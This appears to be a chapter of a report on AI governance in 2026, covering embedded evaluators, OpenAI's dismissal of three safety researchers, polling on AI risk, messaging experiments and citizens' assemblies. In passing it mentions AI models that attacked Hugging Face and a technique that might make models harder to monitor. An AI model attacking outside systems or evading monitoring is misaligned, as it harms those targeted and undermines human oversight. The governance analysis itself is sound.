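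Ajeya Cotra works for METR and earlier researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that talk of auditing makes sense yet, because scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to take control. Accountants can certify a company's books because their profession agrees on how to count money. An AI evaluator has to use judgement, which other experts can correct only if they see the evidence behind it.

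Karpf thinks Amodei's plan is weaker than its supposed model, the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit them because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Karpf also raises the question of pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around 400,000 dollars a year, so an evaluator working beside its staff for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, confirms that it has to compete with the companies for staff. A legislature could address several of these problems by giving evaluators a legal right of entry and paying them from a levy on all frontier companies. These measures would do less about friendships between evaluators and company staff, at least until many more people can do the work.

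OpenAI has moved more slowly than Anthropic. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, though no law obliged him to keep the promise. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised.

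### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees know things that even an embedded evaluator may never see, but their employer can fire them. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when OpenAI asked it to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped run a programme on the arguments that a model is safe, and coined the term "pacing" in its present sense.

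OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini (2026) writes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers but did not disclose details.

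Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking a story to the press about a technique that might make models harder to monitor, and say the leak damaged their own work. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. By her account, the department did not, she opened a sensitive message by accident, and she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been negotiating with other companies about keeping models' written reasoning open to inspection, and says he removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead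 of its short-term interests.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have reputations to defend. In their letter, they concede that the company was still developing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation during the work, so Korbak could easily have broken a rule because he misunderstood what was allowed. A company may also enforce a real rule mainly against people it finds troublesome. Showing that would require knowing whether other employees had shared similar material and kept their jobs.

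The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to stop working with METR, but November's agreements show that it has not. They also feared that colleagues would now keep quiet. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because the remaining employees do not know exactly what the three did wrong. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition on pacing. If fewer sign the next one, it will be hard to tell whether employees are less worried or more cautious about speaking up.

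### Stay or leave

On the day the letter came out, Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who leave can speak more freely and no longer lend the companies their skill or reputation. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September. Those who stay usually reply that a less careful person would take their place, the same argument Open Philanthropy's defenders made about the grant to OpenAI. The argument is more convincing for a job that few people can do, and less convincing from someone who would lose a fortune by resigning.

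Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows both the benefit and the drawback of joining an AI company. He went there to help design Claude's character, which directly affects how a widely used model behaves and which nobody can do from outside. Before publishing his essay about the move, which discusses whether safety-minded people should work at such companies, he showed it to the communications staff of his old and new employers. He says that he was speaking only for himself, and there is no sign that anyone asked him to change the essay. Still, readers would learn more about his view of Anthropic from an essay that the company had not seen before publication.

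If every worried employee took Bengio's advice, the public would gain some outspoken critics but lose its best-informed witnesses. A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 never saw the models that attacked Hugging Face, and METR's investigators depended on people like Korbak who were still inside.

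## Polls and survey experiments: does the public agree?

American pollsters published several surveys on AI in autumn 2026, soon after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Most respondents were uneasy about AI, and far more wanted to slow it down than to stop it.

### What Americans said in September 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. NORC selects its panel by random sampling instead of letting volunteers sign up, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. Sixty-four per cent said AI is developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27 per cent called the pace "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). About eight in ten said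 it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent "very" and 35 per cent "somewhat"). People can be concerned without thinking extinction likely, since someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent can sensibly be somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed this. The second result is more informative because the question mentioned a drawback.

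CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Respondents were optimistic about scientific advances, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall.

Not everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast is worried about extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, before he brought up *The Terminator*. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. An advocate who cites the 64 per cent as support for preventing a takeover by superintelligence is counting some people who are worried about something else.

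### Support for particular demands

Some of the measures advocates ask for are much more popular than others. The poll behind the superintelligence statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), is still the most direct evidence on a superintelligence ban. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Quinnipiac's autumn poll comes closest to covering the other demands. It asked people to choose, from four options, the one closest to their own view of what American AI companies should do about the pace of development.

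| Demand | Closest question | Pollster | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows them down? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 86 per cent for, 9 per cent against |
| Pacing | What should companies do about the pace of AI? | Quinnipiac University Poll | 47 per cent chose slowing down |
| A pause | The same question | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 per cent chose stopping until someone can evaluate safety |
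| A ban on superintelligence | Should anyone develop it before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | Future of Life Institute | 64 per cent said no; 5 per cent preferred the unregulated status quo |

Independent safety standards have overwhelming support. Pacing also has a majority, at 77 per cent, if we assume that the 30 per cent who wanted companies to stop would prefer a slowdown to nothing. Stopping does not have a majority. Quinnipiac's option only loosely matches the 2023 pause letter, because the letter's signatories asked for a pause of at least six months and the poll option had no fixed end.

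The polls asked different questions, so the 30 per cent who chose stopping do not necessarily contradict the 64 per cent who opposed superintelligence. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which could include models that people already use, and offered slowing down as a compromise. A person could consistently want companies to slow down on ordinary AI and never start work on superintelligence. An independent pollster could test support for a ban properly by asking about superintelligence by name and mentioning the main arguments against a ban, such as delayed cures for diseases and the chance that China would go ahead alone.

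None of these results shows whether Americans support the harder parts of Amodei's plan, in which rival companies would agree on limits and the US government would make a deal with an authoritarian one. The results also don't cover the criminal penalties for executives in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Concern about China could affect the answers a good deal. Slightly under half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government's approach to AI to include competing with China, and some of them might stop supporting a slowdown if they expected China not to join it.

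### Polls that advocates pay for

Polls that advocates commission often use ordinary sampling methods. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on 10 and 11 June for its *AI Crosstabs* (2026). It weighted the answers by factors including age, race, education, past vote and whether respondents had passed attention checks. Many independent pollsters use similar methods.

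Wording is a more common problem. In September 2025 Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, giving examples that included the development of nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63 per cent answered yes, 17 per cent answered no, and 20 per cent were unsure. The examples push people towards yes, and answering yes commits them to very little, since criminals could use almost any technology dangerously. Demand Progress also asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release but, unlike Quinnipiac, did not mention any cost.

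Even so, advocates have not created the public's unease by asking loaded questions, since independent polls have mostly found similar results. AP-NORC found about as much support for human control as the Future of Life Institute's poll for the declaration did. The Demand Progress figure of 63 per cent is lower than the 73 per cent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival.

Public support for a ban on superintelligence is more doubtful, because the main poll showing it comes from the organisation that wants the ban. A campaign group can choose not to publish unfavourable polls, so outsiders may see only the favourable ones.

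### How firm the opinions are

Few voters consider AI a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. Most of those who prioritised AI must therefore have had other concerns, perhaps jobs.

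People can care about extinction and still rank it low. A parent who cannot pay the rent will probably put the cost of living first, whatever they think about the long-term future. Others may see no point in ranking a problem they feel helpless about. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," Theusch said. But the result means that before September a politician could have ignored the public's fear of extinction without losing many votes.

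Answers also depend on the question. Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 53 per cent of respondents had a favourable overall impression of AI and 40 per cent an unfavourable one. A month later, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reported an Economist/YouGov poll in which 51 per cent were pessimistic about AI and 25 per cent optimistic. A person can like a chatbot that helps with homework and still be pessimistic about where the technology is heading. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found more Americans using chatbots even though views of AI's impact and speed tilted negative.

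*Public Attitudes on AI* (2025), a survey of Americans by SCIMEP, a research group at the University of Wisconsin, found majorities that campaigners on either side could cite. About 59 per cent at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 66 per cent that it would "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits". More people expected it to make life better for the average person than worse, by 45 per cent to 35.

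### Did September change people's minds?

Americans were becoming more negative about AI well before September. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent.

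The evidence of a further jump in September is mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern. In its poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. But when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53 per cent said more harm, about the same share as in March.

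The share of people who think AI is moving too fast does little to settle whether the public agrees. It was 60 per cent of registered voters in a poll from early 2026, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 71 per cent in the Economist/YouGov poll in May, and 64 per cent in AP-NORC's poll in late September. The differences probably reflect the pollsters' different questions and samples, rather than a rise in concern in the spring and a fall after the warnings. Fox, for instance, asked about the use of AI, and AP-NORC about its development.

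The age pattern is equally unclear. In the Fox poll, people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say things were moving too fast, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among the under-30s than among those 60 and over. Young people may have changed their minds during the year, as Gallup's findings suggest, or these conflicting results too may come from differences between the polls.

Pollsters can measure change much better by asking the same people the same question twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, most of whom it had also surveyed in February and March. Both rounds were too early to capture any change in September, but a third round would show whose views had changed.

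*Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 14 September 2026), by the editor of the magazine Noema, argued that AI leaders would frighten the public instead of reassuring it by admitting that AI is dangerous. Quinnipiac's stable figure on daily life offers little support for this claim but doesn't refute it, because people who hear that AI might escape human control could become more afraid for the future without expecting more trouble in their own daily lives.

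### Outside the United States

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) provides some of the best evidence from other countries. It surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, which together have more than two-fifths of the world's population. Respondents in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in South Africa and India.

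Almost everyone likes both safety and innovation, so Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to make people choose. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary proposals. One proposal might favour innovation, let AI companies regulate themselves and apply in one country, while the other might favour safety and put governments in charge under an international arrangement. The features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people picked a proposal.

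Safety had the largest effect on which proposals people chose. They chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for governments over companies and for international rules over national ones were about a quarter as large.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was too small to rule out chance. The countries differed more over who should be in charge:

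- Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred governments to companies. Brazilians slightly preferred companies to regulate themselves, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.
- Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international rules. The Chinese preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference.

The second difference matters for pacing because advocates want an agreement that includes the two leading AI powers, and those are the two countries where Lundgren and Tallberg found no preference for international rules. But support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI at work or in policing, and people might see an agreement on frontier AI as more like arms control.

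Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did. This is some evidence against critics' view that AI safety is an elite concern.

The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, but not human extinction or superintelligence. It therefore shows a preference for caution about AI in general, but not whether Indians or Brazilians would accept a ban on superintelligence. None of the seven countries is among the world's poorest, and the weaker results in India and China suggest that people in fast-growing economies may put more weight on what they would lose from a delay.

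### Whom people trust

Many people accept warnings about AI but do not trust the companies that issue some of those warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Seventy-eight per cent said the companies wanted to replace human workers, and the same share said they wanted to give themselves more power, but 71 per cent also thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances. Amodei is therefore an awkward messenger, because he heads one of the companies that most Americans distrust.

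Governments aren't widely trusted either. In the Fox poll, 63 per cent weren't confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a similar share to Fox's earlier polls since 2023, but 57 per cent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent thought neither party would do a good job.

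Two years earlier, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, had put the same questions to 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts. Over half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-profits to manage the risks of advanced AI. About 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts chose technology companies, and voters were warier of national governments than experts were. Voters rated the survey's 18 risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did, and were keener to slow AI down. The 120 experts were a small fraction of the 8,000 conference authors the researchers had emailed.

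Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined treaties and non-profits in a single answer, so their result cannot show how many people would trust a campaign group. The 2026 questions about companies, parties and the government don't show this either. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman does not necessarily trust Max Tegmark, and people who generally distrust powerful institutions may well distrust a foundation that accepts millions of dollars from billionaires.

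### What warnings do to the people who hear them

Critics such as Seth Lazar and Timnit Gebru worry that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw randomly assigned news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. All groups then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

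The warnings had a small effect on fear of catastrophe. On a scale of 1 to 5, the existential headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7 and 6 per cent of the length of the scale. If these warnings distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The results were as follows:

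| What people rated about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened | 1 to 10 | –0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. The fall of 0.42 is the only real hint of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the fall. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

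This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't stop a person worrying about bias, but much weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments. Respondents could give every danger a high rating, whereas an editor has one front page and a committee has a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint was about accountability and political priorities, so the experiments are barely relevant to it.

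Longer warnings seem to move people more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read a packet of articles about AI. Describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", made little or no difference. But 97 of the participants read articles about severe dangers, including a comparison with nuclear weapons, and their views of AI shifted substantially in a single session. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that at the Harvard event on existential risk in March 2026, the median estimate among 89 attendees rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people new to the subject moved most. That survey had no comparison group, and some attendees may have raised their estimates partly because they had just heard a persuasive speaker.

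None of these studies shows how long the effects last, but they do mean that advocates can help create the opinions they later cite. Every political movement does this, and persuading people is not undemocratic. But once a campaign has persuaded the public that AI may kill everyone, a poll in which the public agrees is no additional evidence that it will. Similarly, if AI companies' advertising persuades the public that AI will bring benefits, a poll showing that belief is no additional evidence that it will.

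### Agreeing with someone and authorising them

Suppose two-thirds of the passengers on a bus think the driver is going too fast. A passenger who tells the driver this is reporting their opinion correctly, but it doesn't mean the others want that passenger to take the wheel or negotiate a speed limit with the bus company on their behalf. They might prefer someone else, or want a say in the limit.

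Quinnipiac's respondents could support independent safety standards without choosing METR to apply them. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they also answered without first hearing evidence from both sides.

Authority can also exist without agreement. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but he can still refuse to regulate it because he won an election. Advocates who want the same standards as most Americans have no such power. They can fairly tell Trump that most of the public disagrees with him, and the polls are a good answer to critics who say that a small elite wants to impose safety rules on everybody else. Advocates who want companies to stop altogether cannot use that answer, since only 30 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents chose that option.

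A pollster could come closer to measuring authorisation by naming a safety non-profit, a trade union, a congressional committee and an AI company, and asking respondents which, if any, should speak for them on AI. Even a clear winner would lack the accountability of an elected representative, because the respondents could not remove it.

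## Citizens' assemblies and official scientific panels

Most people who answer a poll about superintelligence think about the question for a few seconds, whereas members of a citizens' assembly, who are ordinary people picked by lot, spend several days on it and hear from experts who disagree. Governments have also appointed panels of scientists to report what researchers know about AI. Unlike campaigners, the members of both kinds of body are chosen by someone else.

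### How an assembly works

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into stages before, during and after the meetings. A government, council or company begins by writing the remit, which sets the question the members must answer and the limits on their answer. It usually hires an outside organiser. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) compares the organiser's role to that of a firm supplying an election system.

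The organiser then holds a lottery in two rounds. For Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, the organisers wrote to about 30,000 randomly selected addresses. Fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. A computer then picked 110 of them to match the population on traits such as age, education and region, and on how worried they were about climate change. Without that last criterion, the assembly would probably have had too many members who already cared a lot about the climate, since such people are the most likely to volunteer.

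The members spend the first sessions reading a briefing and questioning witnesses from different sides. Next they discuss the question at small tables, each with a facilitator who stops the most confident people from doing all the talking. Finally they draft recommendations, vote on them and send them to whoever commissioned the assembly.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, designed a variant called a deliberative poll. Its organisers survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants don't have to agree on a text, and the result is the change in their private answers. If a similar group that did not attend answers the same two surveys, the organisers can also tell how much of the change came from the event rather than the week's news.

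### What gives the result authority

If an assembly's members resemble the public, their verdict is a fair guess at what the public would think given the same time and evidence. The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks this gives an assembly less authority than its supporters suppose. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he draws on Hanna Pitkin's point that a group which merely resembles the people can only supply information about them. Nobody authorised its members to commit anyone else, and they do not have to account for their decision afterwards, since the assembly has probably disbanded by the time voters object.

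An assembly therefore has to get its authority from voters or from a body that voters can remove. In 2017 an Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the following year 66 per cent of voters approved the necessary constitutional change. President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 French citizens "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The Cambridge review board's rules on DNA research had force because the city council adopted them.

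Farrell and Hahrie Han go further in *AI and democratic publics*, arguing that people who discuss AI and democracy pay too much attention to assemblies and too little to lasting publics. Farrell describes real democracy as a struggle over power and resources that sometimes stays peaceful and produces decent policies. Although they were not chosen by lottery, the unions and parents' groups that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* were, by that standard, practising democracy in a way that people at a weekend discussion are not.

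### What can bias it

Whoever writes an assembly's question can largely determine its answer. If a company asks how to test superintelligence, for example, the members cannot easily reply that nobody should build it.

Whoever writes the briefing has almost as much influence, especially on AI. A briefing could truthfully open with either the median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction from Katja Grace's 2023 survey or the London survey, in which extinction was not researchers' main worry. Organisers usually ask a committee with members from each side to approve the text, which works only if the sides can agree on who belongs on the committee.

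Members who leave can also change the result. Suppose 100 members are evenly divided over whether to slow AI down, and then 5 supporters of a slowdown stop coming, along with 20 opponents who find the subject far-fetched. The remaining members vote 45 to 30 for slowing down, so the organisers can report a 60 per cent majority although nobody has changed their mind. Many organisers pay members and cover their childcare to prevent this, but they should also publish how the people who left had answered at the start.

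### What has been tried on AI

Companies and public bodies have consulted people about AI in several ways, most of which fall well short of a full assembly.

| Exercise | Participants | Question | Force of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should an AI model follow? | None promised; one clause later helped to train a released model |
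| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, each testing its own method | What rules should AI systems follow? | None |
| Meta's Community Forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each, from several countries | How should chatbots treat their users, different cultures and personal data? | Advice to Meta |
| Anthropic's AI interviewer, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How do you use AI, and what do you hope to use it for? | None |
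| Snohomish County civic assembly, Washington state | 40 residents | How should local government use AI? | Recommendations to the county |

Anthropic ran the first of these with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Participants used an online tool to propose principles and vote on other people's, submitting 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. About half of the public's principles overlapped with the company's own. Anthropic then trained a research model on the public's principles, and the political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard version. But the participants did not question witnesses or discuss anything face to face, so the exercise was closer to a poll in which people could write their own questions.

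OpenAI chose its ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. It said in its call for proposals that the experiments were not meant to be binding, "at least for now". Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

Meta's forums came closest to proper deliberation. In 2022, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a machine.

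The Snohomish County assembly is the clearest publicly run example. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that its members met over three weekends and spent more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 hours each. They discussed bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. Members of Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a regulator for digital services and openness about decisions made by algorithms, according to the essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

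A much smaller British group came closer to discussing catastrophe. In November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data took 11 members of the public to events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. They heard the safety debate first-hand and asked for a global body, involving citizens, to govern AI.

None of these organisers asked participants to decide whether companies should slow or stop developing frontier AI. Campaigners who say a well-informed public would choose a slowdown are therefore guessing, as are company heads who say it would not.

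### Grading one exercise

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for judging how much power an organisation has handed over. They modelled it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. For a decision about when a company may release a new model, the six levels might look like this:

- **Level 0:** the company decides alone.
- **Level 1:** it asks the public and then does what it likes with the answer.
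- **Level 2:** the public process produces a rule, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** the company cannot veto the rule.
- **Level 4:** a binding process starts automatically in certain conditions, for instance whenever a model passes a test of dangerous abilities.
- **Level 5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

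Ovadya and colleagues grade Collective Constitutional AI as a move from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic removed duplicates from the public's principles, reworded some of them and decided what to do with the rest. The exercise could have reached level 2 if the company had decided beforehand how it would handle the principles, and level 3 if it had also promised to adopt the outcome.

The framework has a separate checklist for the quality of the process. Anthropic's exercise would score fairly well on representing American adults, but worse on representing the people affected, because Claude has users worldwide. It would score poorly on deliberation, and it would also score poorly on accountability because no outside body could object if Anthropic ignored the answers. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with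 help from the model and a few outside experts.

A high level does not guarantee a democratic process. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay up, reaches level 4 because Meta must obey its rulings, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against making a poor process binding, because a company would then have to follow a bad decision.

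They leave open which decisions organisations should hand over, but think the case for doing so is stronger when a decision affects outsiders, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort. The decision to build superintelligence meets these conditions far better than decisions about a chatbot's manners.

### Adjusting the technology or deciding whether to build it

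The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that no AI company has asked the public whether to build the technology at all. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), published on 26 November, responds to a statement in which Amodei denied wanting to "surrender human free will" to AI and said he had always wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern it. Lovely argues that any such process would have to start with whether to build AI. Companies ask people only how they would adjust it, then use or ignore the answers as they please, so he regards the consultations as little more than "market research".

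This accurately describes every company exercise in the table. Lovely's further claim, that nobody would vote for the technology if they had the chance, is less well supported. No such vote has taken place, and only 30 per cent of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted companies to stop. Lovely might reply that Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", not machines designed to replace human labour in general, which is how Amodei himself has described AI. An assembly could ask the question in both Lovely's terms and the companies' and see whether the answers differ.

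Amodei's position has shifted during 2026. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, and admitted this was awkward for him to say. In February the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him who should write the principles Claude follows. He described three ways to improve them: Anthropic revises its own text, outsiders compare the constitutions of rival companies, and society beyond the industry contributes, as in the 2023 exercise. He also raised the "crazy idea" of giving representative government some input, but said he wouldn't do it now "because the legislative process is so slow".

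By June he was asking for binding laws. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He proposes a system like the one for aircraft, in which qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that would speed up the other three

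The government could block or reverse a release. In September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would hand his company over to the government. In a reply quoted by Lovely, he said that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which would be "the work of years".

Lovely concludes that Amodei would never accept being fully subordinate to any government. The June proposal counts against this to some extent, because officials could stop Anthropic from selling a model it had spent heavily on. But Lovely's main objection stands, because they could do so only once the model existed. Their role would be like that of aviation regulators, who decide whether a particular aeroplane is safe to fly but not whether there should be aeroplanes.

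Legislatures' slowness is a real problem, but they are not as consistently slow as Amodei suggests. Congress can move quickly when its members agree, as it did on the Patriot Act. If it takes three years to act on AI, companies can either decide everything themselves in the meantime or wait. Amodei has moved towards waiting, since he wrote in September that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Until companies slow down, delay in Congress favours those that keep building, including his.

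In the June essay, Amodei also describes public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should". The public can question him but cannot remove him. He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but the public does not choose the trustees either. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) makes the same complaint about Sam Altman, who had said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. How much harm to accept is the kind of question Ana and Ben disagreed on, and Altman has no special competence to answer it for them.

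### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, seek to give the public a say in the decision that companies have kept for themselves (Landemore and Tang, 2026). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". They argue that the race would continue even if all three men meant it, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down first would give the other an advantage. American companies and officials cite China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

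Landemore and Tang think such a race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, the more common comparison, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt comes from a story of Rousseau's, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after a hare. In Landemore and Tang's comparison, the stag is AI that develops slowly enough for people to make it safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

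Some invented numbers show what follows. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country.

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 3 | 2 |

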